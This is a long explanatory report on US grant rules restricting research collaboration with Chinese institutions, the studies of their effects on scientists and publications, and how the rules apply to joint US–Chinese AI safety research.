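The permitted collaboration in the second row could still violate the terms of the American's NSF award, even though the award pays for none of it. Federal disclosure forms count in-kind help, such as laboratory space, as research support. If Beihang gives her free use of its wind tunnel for the private project, the NSF could reasonably say that she has received research support from a restricted entity.

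A doctoral student or technician not named in the proposal as senior/key personnel has none of these personal duties. The letter's wording would let her take a summer job at Beihang. But if she and her supervisor write a paper on the NSF-funded work with a Beihang colleague, the supervisor may have breached these duties.

The ban extends to employees, so it also applies to people who later take jobs at restricted entities. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* warns researchers that this can include their former students and postdoctoral fellows. Under the university's reading, researchers must stop working with them on NSF-funded projects, even those they began together at Rochester. The university also treats unpaid and voluntary appointments as positions.

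The NSF did not define "collaboration" in the letter. The law firm Steptoe advises grant holders to check joint publications, visiting scholars, shared data and projects that involve several institutions. It adds that the NSF's wording mentions contracts and so might even cover buying standard research tools from a listed company, though the firm thinks the NSF may not have intended this.

Universities have had to define "collaboration" themselves. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* tells researchers to assume that it includes co-authoring a paper from NSF-funded work and sharing unpublished results, software or materials for a joint project. It also tells them to ask before submitting a paper that merely acknowledges support involving a restricted entity. This is a cautious guess about how the NSF will interpret the word. It is probably right about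 co-authorship, since it would be odd to forbid a collaboration but allow the resulting paper.

The NSF plans to put the ban into its new grant guide, and published a second draft of the guide for comment on 28 October. FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biology societies, welcomed the NSF's decisions to tie the ban to named lists and to keep the protection for international conferences and exchanges that involve open and reciprocal sharing of scientific information. A grant holder could therefore still attend an open conference where Beihang professors speak.

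The researcher and an official with authority to bind the university would both certify compliance when the university submits a proposal. After that, the university must still identify and deal with forbidden activities before it spends NSF money.

### Which institutions the NSF's ban would cover

The NSF's appendix contains twelve lists, a count given by both RPI and Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. There are fewer issuing bodies than lists, since a department may keep several. The compliance office at the University of California, San Francisco, groups the lists under seven headings: the Defense Department, Commerce's export-control bureau, Treasury's sanctions office, the State Department, the Federal Communications Commission, the Department of Homeland Security, and Customs and Border Protection.

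UCSF points out that these bodies set up their lists under different laws and for different purposes, and that the lists carry different legal restrictions. *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticizes the United States on the same point, arguing that it never wrote these lists to block research cooperation.

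This is largely true of the Entity List, since Commerce's rules do not restrict publishable fundamental research. It is also true of the communications regulator's list, which covers telecoms equipment, and probably of the customs lists, the best known of which cover goods made by forced labour. But the newspaper's argument fails for the Section 1286 list. Congress asked for that list to protect American university research, and has itself attached a ban on joint work to it.

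Commentators disagreed about how much of Chinese science the NSF's ban would affect. In his "most collaborations" article in *Science*, Mervis claimed that the ban would reach nearly all Chinese research institutions. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) described the lists as covering many Chinese companies and some universities.

AIP is right by a count of institutions. China has more than 3,000 colleges and universities, and even the July edition of the Section 1286 list has only 88 institutions in mainland China, some of them military academies or laboratories. The Entity List adds more, but far too few to make up the difference. *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), a 14 July article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), found that none of Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang was listed as a whole university.

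Counting institutions, however, understates the ban's effect on research, because the listed universities include several of China's largest engineering schools, while most Chinese colleges do little research that an American scientist would want to join. The Phoenix article also names Sichuan University and Sun Yat-sen University as listed, along with the medical universities of the army, navy and air force. RPI is more careful about Sichuan and refers to "certain listings/affiliated entities", so a researcher needs to check which part of the university is on which list.

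The largest uncertainty is whether the Defense Department's entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences covers every institute or only the headquarters and the named affiliates. If it covers every institute, the ban would cut off a big share of the Chinese scientists with whom Americans publish. Otherwise, the effect would be much smaller. Under either reading, the ban covers some Chinese institutions, including many of the important ones, but it does not cover nearly all Chinese institutions.

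Whether a collaboration is allowed can change quickly because the NSF does not control the lists. Nine days after the Phoenix article appeared, the Defense Department added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its list. Had the NSF's ban been in force, an American chemist with a co-author at Fudan would have begun violating it on 23 July.

### The budget office's country-wide restriction

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has proposed a ban that doesn't depend on lists of universities. Its draft rule of 29 May 2026 would add section 2 CFR 200.220 to the federal grant rules. The section would bar grant holders from spending federal money on bilateral or multilateral work with a covered country or organisation, according to *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government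 Contracts.

Covered countries would include foreign adversaries, "countries of particular concern", and countries subject to sanctions or restrictions related to national security, defence or intelligence. China would clearly qualify. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, who thinks the last category could include American allies because the United States once restricted semiconductor exports to 17 members of the European Union. OMB may not have meant to cover allies, but university lawyers would have to take the wording seriously.

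OMB cited the Wolf Amendment as a precedent for its proposal, but the amendment restricts only two agencies and usually does not apply to projects that include a partner from a third country. OMB's proposal would cover those projects too, so one participant from a covered Chinese institution could force American grant holders out of a consortium.

The rule would most affect fields where hundreds of institutions share one machine. Zhang reports that it could end grants to Americans who work on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The project's other members would be unlikely to expel the Chinese ones so that Americans could keep their grants. Without express authorisation in law, each project would need an exception from a political appointee at the agency.

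The draft also limits partners from friendly countries. Agencies could not normally make awards directly to foreign organisations, though these could still receive money through an American grant holder. When deciding whether to allow work abroad, agencies would consider whether it gave access to resources the United States lacks and whether the foreign partner could do the work as well as an American one.

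OMB (2026) would also change the rulebook's legal status from guidance to regulation. Agencies now adopt the rulebook through their own regulations and grant terms, whereas under the proposal a future amendment would bind every agency on the same date. OMB argues that this mostly matches existing practice, since agencies have rarely written their own new rules after an amendment. But it would make it easier for a single office to change the terms of collaboration across the whole government.

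The American Council on Education (2026), which represents colleges and universities, noted in August that the NSF had written the first draft of its guide to match OMB's proposed rule. By October, after receiving more than 3,000 comments, the NSF had removed that language and promised to wait for a final government-wide rule. It kept the restricted-entity ban, which can therefore go ahead even if Congress blocks OMB's rule.

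### Permission to co-author at NIH and NASA

NIH has published no comparable ban, but scientists report that it has been controlling co-authorship less openly. On 2 June 2026, R&D World reported that NIH was requiring grant holders to get permission for some papers with foreign co-authors. The Phoenix article, citing Science, says NIH had told some grant holders that they needed prior approval for any paper with an author at a foreign institution, even if all the research took place in the United States.

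Part of the reported demand has a basis in NIH's published policy, which already requires grant holders to get approval to add a "foreign component", meaning a significant part of the project done abroad. NIH's examples include work with a scientist at a foreign site that is likely to lead to a joint paper. The reported demand goes further because it applies even when none of the work was done abroad. If a Boston biologist's postdoctoral fellow moved to Oxford before their paper appeared, the biologist would apparently need permission to publish with the fellow.

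The demand covers all foreign countries, not only China. NIH has not published it, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether it treats a co-author in Shanghai differently from one in Oxford. A researcher who receives such a demand can't check it against a published text and may not know whether a colleague at another university has received a different version.

NASA, by contrast, relies on the Wolf Amendment, and R&D World reported that the agency had been warning grant holders about papers with researchers in China. The statute does not mention papers, but NASA treats a joint paper as bilateral collaboration. This is easier to defend than NASA's decision to count Chinese universities as "China", because co-authors have normally worked together. But the statute restricts spending, and researchers often publish after the grant money has run out. A Chinese address on such a paper is weak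 evidence that anyone spent NASA's money on working with China.

### What is in force in December 2026

Some university notices gave 1 October 2026 as the starting date for the NSF's ban, but the NSF's letter specified only that it would start some time in fiscal year 2027, together with the new grant guide or the agency's acquisition policy. The guide was still a draft when its second comment period closed on 27 November. On 4 December McKenzie described the restrictions as proposed, and as a watered-down version of what the NSF had first published.

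| Restriction | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defense Department ban on joint research with Section 1286 institutions | In force |
| NASA's ban on bilateral work with China | In force |
| NSF ban on work with restricted entities | Proposed |
| OMB's country-wide ban | Proposed, and blocked by Congress through 11 December |
| NIH permission for foreign co-authors | Reported by grant holders, but not published |

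Although the table lists the NSF's restrictions as proposed, the University of South Alabama tells its researchers that the agency has already begun applying them in some award reviews. The NSF can probably do this without the new guide, because the TRUST process already allows it to demand changes to a risky project. An applicant could therefore lose a Chinese partner before the policy is formally adopted.

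Congress blocked OMB's rule in the stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The law postpones the rule without repealing it, so OMB could finish its work when the block expires, unless Congress renews the block. The Wolf Amendment also depends on annual spending laws, but stopgap laws normally carry such conditions forward.

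The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a bill pending in the U.S. Congress, would create a statutory ban, covering all agencies, on federally funded collaboration with listed entities.

### A ban or a judgement about each tie

Supporters of a ban argue that grants are public money to which nobody has a right, and that a scientist who values her work with Beihang can pay for it from another source. They also argue that reviewers can't see the most important risk. A programme officer can read a proposal about heat-resistant alloys but can't know whether the Chinese co-author's laboratory shares staff with a missile project. The Defense Department may have intelligence about this that it can't show to a university, in which case a listing is the only usable warning.

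Supporters of bans draw their main figures from the House China committee's count of defence-funded papers with Chinese co-authors from June 2023 to June 2025. About half of those papers involved China's defence research and industry. The committee concludes that officials approved far too many bad ties when they were free to judge each one. Congressional critics have also complained that some universities now designing safeguards for federal research have worked with institutions tied to China's defence sector, and so cannot credibly police their own staff.

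The dates weaken the first of these conclusions. The Defense Department introduced its matrix in June 2023, the month the committee's count begins, and applied it to new proposals. Papers typically appear years after the grants that paid for them, so most of those counted must come from awards made before the matrix existed. The count is therefore better evidence against having no systematic review than against reviewing each tie. All the papers also predate the ban, which took effect in October 2025. To find out whether the matrix worked, the committee would need to follow awards made after June 2023 for several years.

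Universities reply that they can tell dangerous partnerships from harmless ones. Harvard's *Collaborations with Institutions on the Federal Restricted Parties List* (2024) describes how this worked before the bans. Each school's export-control administrator checked a partner against the government's lists, then judged the risk using public information and anything a federal agency had told the university. A listing prompted an inquiry but did not automatically end the collaboration, so an epidemiologist who shared influenza data with a listed university could expect a different decision from an engineer who shared turbine designs.

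This approach is better at separating the two cases, but it requires information and some independence from the professor whose work is under review. Universities are short of information and have an interest in keeping productive scientists happy. NSF officials told GAO that they were handling cases ad hoc, so universities also have no long record of careful federal reviews to learn from that caught the bad collaborations and allowed the good ones.

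The argument for a ban is also stronger for some lists than for others. Concern about shared staff and instruments is reasonable when a university has a hypersonics laboratory. A company that customs officials have listed over its treatment of workers may deserve a boycott, but that doesn't make a joint paper with its chemists a danger to American research. The NSF treats both cases alike by adopting twelve lists at once. The Defense Department's statute handles this better because it starts with a list drawn up for research and lets officials waive the ban in the national interest.

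### Why universities avoid permitted work

Under the proposed NSF rule, a professor could lawfully write a privately funded paper with a colleague at Beihang, but her university may still discourage her, mostly because of the False Claims Act.

The False Claims Act makes an organisation liable if it knowingly makes a false claim for government money. "Knowingly" includes recklessness, so a university can't protect itself by failing to check. If it wrongly certifies that a researcher has no forbidden ties and then draws on her grant, its requests for that money may count as false claims. The government can sue for three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives colleagues a financial reason to check a researcher's publications for forbidden ties.

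Suppose the NSF grant is worth $1 million and the government treats all of it as lost. The university could owe $3 million before penalties. If its lawyers put the chance of that at 1 per cent, the expected cost is $30,000, and an investigation would be expensive even if the university won. The benefit of the Beihang paper goes mainly to the professor and her field, so an administrator loses very little by saying no.

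The Supreme Court held in *SuperValu* (2023) that liability under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant actually believed, so a university that honestly reads an ambiguous word in a reasonable way has not knowingly made a false claim. The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. But a university would have to raise these defences after an investigation had begun, and the NSF's certification would be some evidence that the agency considers such ties important.

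The NSF has not defined "collaboration", so a compliance officer can't tell a professor with confidence that sharing a data set or hosting a visitor is safe. It is also unclear whether the ban will apply to existing grants, or whether the NSF will ask for new certifications during an award. Steptoe therefore recommends that universities stop leaving grant applications to individual faculty members and set up a central review, with "surveillance by staff with expertise in NSF policies and practices".

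Checking the lists adds to the work. RPI tells its professors not to check all twelve on their own, because the government updates them so often. It strongly encourages them to consult its compliance team before they begin or continue any international collaboration, including those outside China. Donovan expects universities to respond to OMB's proposal with similar caution, limiting their foreign work and asking for an exception only when they absolutely must. A professor who needs an answer before a conference deadline may decide it is simpler to find an American co-author.

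## What the restrictions have done to science and scientists

Joint papers between the United States and China have become rarer, as one would expect if universities and professors avoid even lawful work with China. Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, counted articles from 2016 to 2021 in Web of Science, an index of scholarly journals. Papers with authors in both countries fell from 2.71 per cent of the world's output in 2019 to 2.36 per cent in 2021. Their share of China's papers fell from 12 per cent to 8 per cent over the whole period.

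The comparison with Europe is decent evidence that the fall in US-Chinese co-authorship reflects a problem specific to the United States, and not just the pandemic. The pandemic kept Chinese scientists from travelling, which should have hurt their work with Europeans as well as Americans, but papers by Chinese and European co-authors kept gaining share through 2021. Wagner and Cai also argue that the fall began in 2019, before the pandemic, but this argument is weaker because their own figures show the US-Chinese share peaking that year.

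Such counts can exaggerate the damage. China's total output was growing, and if it grew by half while the number of joint papers stayed the same, the joint share would fall from 12 per cent to 8. A paper by a scientist with posts in both countries also counts as joint, even if she wrote it alone. Wagner and Cai found signs of fewer such authors after 2018, when a second post in China had become a legal risk. Some collaborations that seem to have ended may therefore be the same research published with one fewer address. Kitajima and Okamura tracked researchers' affiliations from year to year as well as papers, and found the same turn from convergence to divergence, but they too relied on the addresses authors list on their papers.

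### American scientists with Chinese co-authors

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed American life scientists to find out whether they did worse work or simply found other partners, which a count of papers can't show. In August 2018, the director of NIH had written to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, at the start of the inquiries that led to many scientists losing their jobs. The team compared 35,140 senior researchers who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had foreign co-authors but none in China.

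The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group changed and then compares the changes. Comparing the two groups only after 2018 would have been misleading, because the researchers with Chinese co-authors had always received more citations. So would comparing each group only with its own past, because recent papers have had less time to collect citations.

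Researchers with other foreign co-authors received an average of 114 citations for a year's papers in 2015–2018 and 47.9 for a year's papers in 2019–2021, a fall of 58 per cent. If citations to researchers with Chinese co-authors had fallen in the same proportion, their average would have dropped from 383.8 to about 161. It dropped to 147.4, nearly 9 per cent lower. After the team adjusted for earlier productivity, NIH funding and Asian ancestry, the shortfall was about 10 per cent. The number of papers in PubMed, the main medical index, fell by only about 2 per cent.

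This shortfall can be attributed to the inquiries only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. They did so before 2019, which supports that assumption, and the gap opened that year, before the pandemic. But most of the later data come from 2020 and 2021. China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, so the pandemic may have disrupted the work of an American with a partner laboratory in Shanghai more than that of one with a partner in Toronto.

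Jia and colleagues compared the losses across fields. Fields that depended more on NIH money lost more, which suggests the inquiries played a part and is hard to attribute to the pandemic. The losses were even more strongly related to how much a field collaborated with China, but closed borders could also explain that. The drop in citations is ambiguous too, because the research may have got worse or other scientists may have become less willing to cite it.

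The team also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom had worked with Chinese colleagues or planned to. NIH had suspended two of them from funding for several years, and one had nearly closed their laboratory. Others no longer started projects in China because they feared that any mistake in their reports would bring scrutiny. They lost access to Chinese equipment and a good way to recruit doctoral students. Two said their best research had come from these partnerships.

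Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common such experiences were. But the statistics suggest that caution spread well beyond the people NIH wrote to, because researchers at universities with publicised investigations did no worse than researchers elsewhere.

### Chinese scientists with American co-authors

*Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison inside China. It followed 23,662 Chinese researchers who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones, and 17,858 who had relied on Europeans and had no American ones. Both groups worked in China, so changes in Chinese policy should have affected them about equally.

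After 2018 the researchers with American ties wrote about 1 per cent fewer papers than expected from the comparison group. They received 6 per cent fewer citations and published 9 per cent fewer papers in leading journals. They found new co-authors outside the United States, but those co-authors had weaker citation records than the Americans they replaced.

Chinese researchers lost more when their American partners had led the work. In most laboratory sciences, the last author on a paper is the senior scientist, who supplies guidance and resources. Chinese researchers who had mostly worked with American last authors published 23 per cent fewer papers in leading journals. The number barely fell for those whose American partners had usually been middle authors, in supporting roles.

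These results depend more on statistical adjustment than the results from Jia's team do. Without adjustment, the two Chinese groups often diverged even before 2018, though not in a way that would explain the later decline.

The effect on Chinese science as a whole is much harder to estimate. The losses in the sample were about 355 leading-journal papers a year, around 1 per cent of China's total. Aghion and colleagues offer a rougher estimate of 20 per cent, which would mean that China published 60,000 such papers in 2021 instead of 72,000. They multiplied the fall in collaboration with Americans on these papers, about 5 percentage points, by four. They chose four because researchers in the sample had lost about four times as much output as the Americans' share of the authorship would suggest.

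That calculation assumes that American policy caused the whole fall. It also assumes that losing an American partner hurt other Chinese scientists as much as it hurt a group the team had picked because it depended on Americans. The true figure is probably well below 20 per cent.

### Students and researchers of Chinese descent

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) sorts people by whether they have Chinese names rather than by their co-authors, so it can include students, most of whom have no co-authors yet. It uses public CVs to follow 129,223 doctoral students and 50,890 graduates of American universities, and publication records to follow researchers. The revised results, from May 2025, compare 2016 to 2019 with earlier years.

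| Outcome | Comparison | Change from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Students with Chinese names start a doctorate in the US | Other doctoral students | 3.5 percentage points lower, against an average of 24% |
| US graduates with Chinese names take their first job in the US | Other US graduates | 3.6 points lower, against an average of 85% |
| Teams in China cite US papers | Their citations of British papers | 1.4 points lower as a share of references |
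| US teams cite papers from China | British teams' citations of such papers | No clear change |
| US-based researchers with Chinese names publish papers | Matched researchers with other names | About 8% fewer |
| US-based researchers with Chinese names stop publishing | Matched researchers with other names | 10% higher rate |
| Researchers in China who relied on US science publish papers | Researchers in China who relied on British science | No clear change |

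The drop in doctoral enrolment was about 15 per cent, and larger among graduates of the best universities. Many of the missing students apparently went to other English-speaking countries. Flynn and colleagues found no increase in enrolment at Chinese universities, which counts against the idea that better Chinese universities had kept these students at home.

The pandemic cannot explain the declines, because the data stop in 2019. But the declines began in 2016, two years before the Justice Department's programme, the NIH letters and new visa limits on Chinese students in sensitive fields. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were reacting to perceived hostility rather than to formal rules. They note that researchers of Chinese descent with no professional ties to China lost about as much output as those with ties, and that enrolment fell much more in Republican-leaning states.

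The timing also fits this explanation somewhat poorly. Most students who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had applied the previous winter, months before Donald Trump became the Republican nominee, and papers published in 2016 usually reported research done earlier. The declines of 2018 and 2019 fit the explanation better.

Similar losses among people with and without Chinese ties could mean that fear spread widely, or that something else had changed for researchers with Chinese names. Chinese doctoral students, for example, were becoming scarcer, and Flynn and colleagues suggest that professors of Chinese descent may rely on them more than other professors do.

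The size of the productivity loss is also unsettled. The estimate was up to 6 per cent in the first version of the study, as Fortune (2024) reported, and is 8 to 11 per cent in the revision, depending on how the team counts papers. An estimate of about 92,000 missing papers is probably too high because it is calculated as if every paper had a single author.

### Fear and departures

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022 for the Asian American Scholar Forum. Scientists founded the forum in response to the case against Gang Chen at MIT. Of the respondents, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States.

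Among survey respondents who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Of the respondents who wanted to avoid grants, 84 per cent said this was because they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, which ties their fear to a particular set of rules.

The other survey results need more caution because the respondents were volunteers, and people who felt strongly about the China Initiative had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this would exaggerate the harm. They also had no comparison group of scientists from other backgrounds. Almost as many respondents attributed feeling unsafe to anti-Asian hatred and violence (65 per cent) as to government investigations (67 per cent), so ending the investigations might have left much of the fear in place.

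Lee and Li (2021), whom Aghion and colleagues cite, surveyed 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16 per cent had unexpectedly ended or suspended work with scientists there. The most common reason, which 61 per cent gave, was that they wanted to keep their distance because of the China Initiative.

NIH director Monica Bertagnolli eventually acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on health research.

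Polls asking scientists whether they are considering leaving the United States are a poor guide to who leaves. In a 2025 *Nature* poll, taken during that year's upheaval in federal science funding, 75 per cent of the American scientists who answered said they were considering it. Xie and colleagues tracked actual departures using the addresses on 2.3 million papers. They found that in 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists of Chinese origin returned to China as in a typical year between 2005 and 2010. By 2021 it was five to six times as many, except in the life sciences.

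The increase had begun long before the China Initiative, as Chinese universities offered more money and better laboratories. The study also reports the number of scientists who returned, not the share, and the pool of those who could have returned was growing. Xie and colleagues note that the returnees were a very small part of the Chinese scientific workforce in America. Jia's team found that American life scientists with Chinese co-authors had become somewhat more likely to move abroad, but few did. Departures therefore seem to have been real but modest up to 2021. These figures are too old to show the effect of the Defense Department's funding ban or of any rule from 2026.

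### Grants and changes of topic

Scientists who stayed could also change what they worked on. Gang Chen, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such moves were and whether they helped. The study matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. The two groups had similar fields, careers, funding and publication records before 2019.

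From 2019 to 2023, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than expected from the comparison. The effects of the pandemic are easier to separate from funding than from papers, because a closed laboratory in Shanghai does not directly stop an American from winning a grant, though it could leave her with weaker results to put in the application.

The data include grants but not applications, so reviewers may have turned against these scientists, or the scientists may have stopped applying, as many of Xie's respondents said they wanted to. An agency could fix biased reviewing on its own, but to get scientists to apply again it would have to win back their trust.

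Li and colleagues measured changes of topic by comparing the journals a scientist cited in new papers with those she had cited before. After 2018, scientists with Chinese ties changed topic more than similar scientists without such ties. Those with Chinese ties who changed topic received about as much federal money as the scientists without them, while those who kept their old topics received less.

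Li and colleagues conclude that changing research topic protected scientists' funding. But scientists chose whether to change, and those with a good, fundable idea in another field were probably the most willing. Scientists of Asian descent and early-career scientists did not get this apparent protection. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, scientists who changed topic lost even more funding.

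Some scientists stopped publishing altogether. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of those with Chinese ties were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the others. The gap is small, but it had not existed before 2019. The data do not show whether those who stopped had retired, joined a company or lost their laboratories.

The study is itself a US-Chinese collaboration. One of its authors works at Northwestern University and two at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is on the Defense Department's Section 1286 list. A Chinese public foundation funded the study, so the department's funding ban did not apply.

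### What happens when a university is listed

*The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) covers more than 360,000 publications by the Seven Sons of National Defence, universities that are all on the Entity List. Their joint papers with Americans grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell sharply. Their work with other Chinese institutions and with other foreign countries kept growing through the pandemic, which makes the virus an unlikely cause of the drop.

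Lu and Xiao call their results preliminary and have not estimated how much of the fall the listings caused. They did not compare the seven universities with similar unlisted ones, which would be the natural test. The United States was also refusing visas to more students and staff from these universities, so fewer of them could have gone to an American laboratory even without the listings.

The history of the list gives another reason to doubt that listing alone caused the decline. Two of the seven universities had been on it since 2001, yet the group's joint work with Americans grew for more than a decade afterwards. This makes sense, because the export rules have never restricted publishable research. Being listed seems to have mattered much more once investigators and funding agencies were looking for Chinese ties.

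Section 1286 listings may have a larger effect because they restrict funding, but the listings of Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are too recent to have affected many published papers.

### Several causes at once

None of these studies isolates the effect of a single American rule. Within about a year, the government began the NIH inquiries and the China Initiative, imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and shortened visas for some Chinese students. Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" as a label for all the restrictions on research ties that began in 2018. The studies therefore can't show how much of the lost work would return if any one restriction were repealed.

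The effect of visa policy is especially hard to isolate. Wagner and Cai report that Chinese students received only about a tenth as many American visas in 2020 as before the pandemic, and both illness and politics contributed to the drop. Flynn and colleagues cite research that found no increase in student visa refusals for Chinese applicants in earlier years. But refusal rates exclude people who never applied because they expected a refusal or because their professors advised them to go to Canada.

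China was also changing its own rules. In March 2020 its government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, according to Flynn and colleagues. The Quincy Institute notes that China's five-year plan for 2016–2020 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since have had no separate section on it. The institute does not conclude from this that the government has lost interest, but Chinese scientists may well have felt less encouraged to work with foreigners.

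Finally, Chinese scientists need American partners less as their own laboratories improve, so joint work would probably have slowed eventually even without restrictions. But better Chinese laboratories should also reduce the need for European partners, and China's work with Europe kept growing while its work with the United States shrank. Together with the larger losses in fields that depend on NIH, this makes it likely that American policy caused a substantial part of the decline, though how large a part is uncertain.

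### What the restrictions protected

Supporters of the restrictions wanted to keep American technology from the Chinese state, not to increase the number of papers published. None of these studies measured whether the restrictions achieved this.

The security benefit of the restrictions would be very hard to measure. A theft that a rule prevented leaves no record, and neither does a successful theft that nobody noticed. Intelligence agencies may know of cases of both kinds, but they keep most of them secret. Know-how also can't be counted the way citations can, and it may take ten years to appear in a weapon.

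Studies of average effects are also bad at detecting rare disasters. Suppose that one joint project in 10,000 would have brought a new Chinese missile into service a year earlier. If the government stopped all 10,000, economists would find a clear loss of papers and citations. They would not detect the benefit of delaying the missile, though it might be worth more than everything the other 9,999 projects would have produced.

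Court cases are the most direct evidence of theft, but few of them involved academic research. In a February 2022 editorial, *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that the programme had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China. This fits the record of the academic prosecutions, but prosecutors can charge only what they can prove in open court. There would also be few cases if the programme had deterred people from passing on secrets.

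Supporters of the restrictions can point to a fall in collaboration between Chinese and American researchers on critical technologies, the fields they worry about most. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article from the Australian security think tank ASPI, reports that this collaboration peaked in 2019 after decades of growth. ASPI takes the fall as a sign that policies to protect research from Chinese exploitation are having an effect, though the United States was still China's largest research partner. The fall does suggest that the policies affected the research they were aimed at, but it improved security only if the lost projects would have given China something useful that it could not have got elsewhere.

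Security officials argue that collaboration passes on know-how that never appears in published papers. The best evidence for this comes from Aghion and colleagues, who set out to measure the harm the restrictions did to research. Chinese scientists' work suffered when they lost American co-authors, most of all in fields that Americans dominated and on projects that Americans had led. The loss should have done little harm if they could learn everything they needed from published papers. Materials science, energy and chemical engineering were among the fields where researchers' output fell most, and all three have military uses.

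The finding supports the officials' premise but does not show that the restrictions made anyone safer. The study does not distinguish laboratories that make missile parts from those that make batteries, and slowing cancer drug research in Shanghai does not improve American security. The interviews by Jia's team also show that know-how was flowing from China to the United States, since Americans lost equipment, students and expertise they had relied on.

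China can also replace the collaborations it loses. The Chinese researchers in Aghion's study found new partners outside the United States, and the team suspects that Europe benefited most. An American ban mainly changes who gets the credit if a laboratory in Munich can teach the same technique.

Chinese companies placed on US export-control lists may respond by doing more of their own research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* estimated that listing raised Chinese manufacturers' research spending, relative to their size, by about 17 per cent in the following year. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that listed companies also applied for more patents between 2017 and 2022. Other economists have found that listing reduced patenting, so the direction of the effect is unsettled. These studies concern companies that lost access to American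 goods, and their situation is quite different from that of a professor who loses a co-author.

The government could find out more than outside economists can, because the Defense Department knows which 80 or so collaborations ended after its August 2026 audits. Its analysts could check what those projects shared, whether the Chinese partners used it in military work, and whether those partners have since obtained the same help elsewhere. The department could publish the totals without naming a source or a scientist.

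## What the rules allow and forbid in joint AI safety research

An American who studies AI safety with a Chinese colleague faces the same rules as one who studies alloys. None of the grant bans exempts safety research, and the science agreement the two governments renewed in 2024 excludes emerging technologies such as AI.

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and try to prevent it. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and develop training methods that make models behave as intended. They also design ways to verify commitments, such as methods one country could use to check how much computing power another had used to train a model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes collaboration on such work from coordination, in which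 governments or companies endorse the same goals but pursue them separately. American research-security rules mostly affect collaboration.

### How much joint work exists

American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, but their joint papers make up a small part of the field. Even in China, fewer than 12 per cent of AI papers had American co-authors and more than 70 per cent had only Chinese authors, according to *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023).

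WIRED counted joint papers by American and Chinese laboratories at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* summarises the results. There were 141 joint papers out of 5,290 in 2025, compared with 134 out of 4,497 the year before, so their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They date the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021 and describe the years since as a split into rival networks.

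Figures for safety research alone are older and less complete. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it was still first in 2022, the last full year in Bucknall's data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The data end just as chatbots were bringing many more people into the field, so they may poorly reflect current collaboration.

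The ranking also depends on what counts as safety. In the neighbouring field of AI bias research, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 13 joint US-Chinese papers, fewer than the US produced with Britain (29), Canada (17) or Germany (14). Those 13 papers were about 3 per cent of the American total but more than a fifth of the Chinese total. If other fields follow this pattern, ending joint work would remove a much larger share of China's research than of America's.

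In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) analysed more than five million AI papers and matched joint papers to similar ones that each country had produced without the other. The joint papers consistently had more impact. The study is decent evidence that joint AI papers are unusually influential, but weaker evidence that collaboration is the reason, because matching can't fully rule out that scientists save their best ideas for international collaborations or that a paper with authors in two countries has more colleagues to cite it.

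### A test for deception, rule by rule

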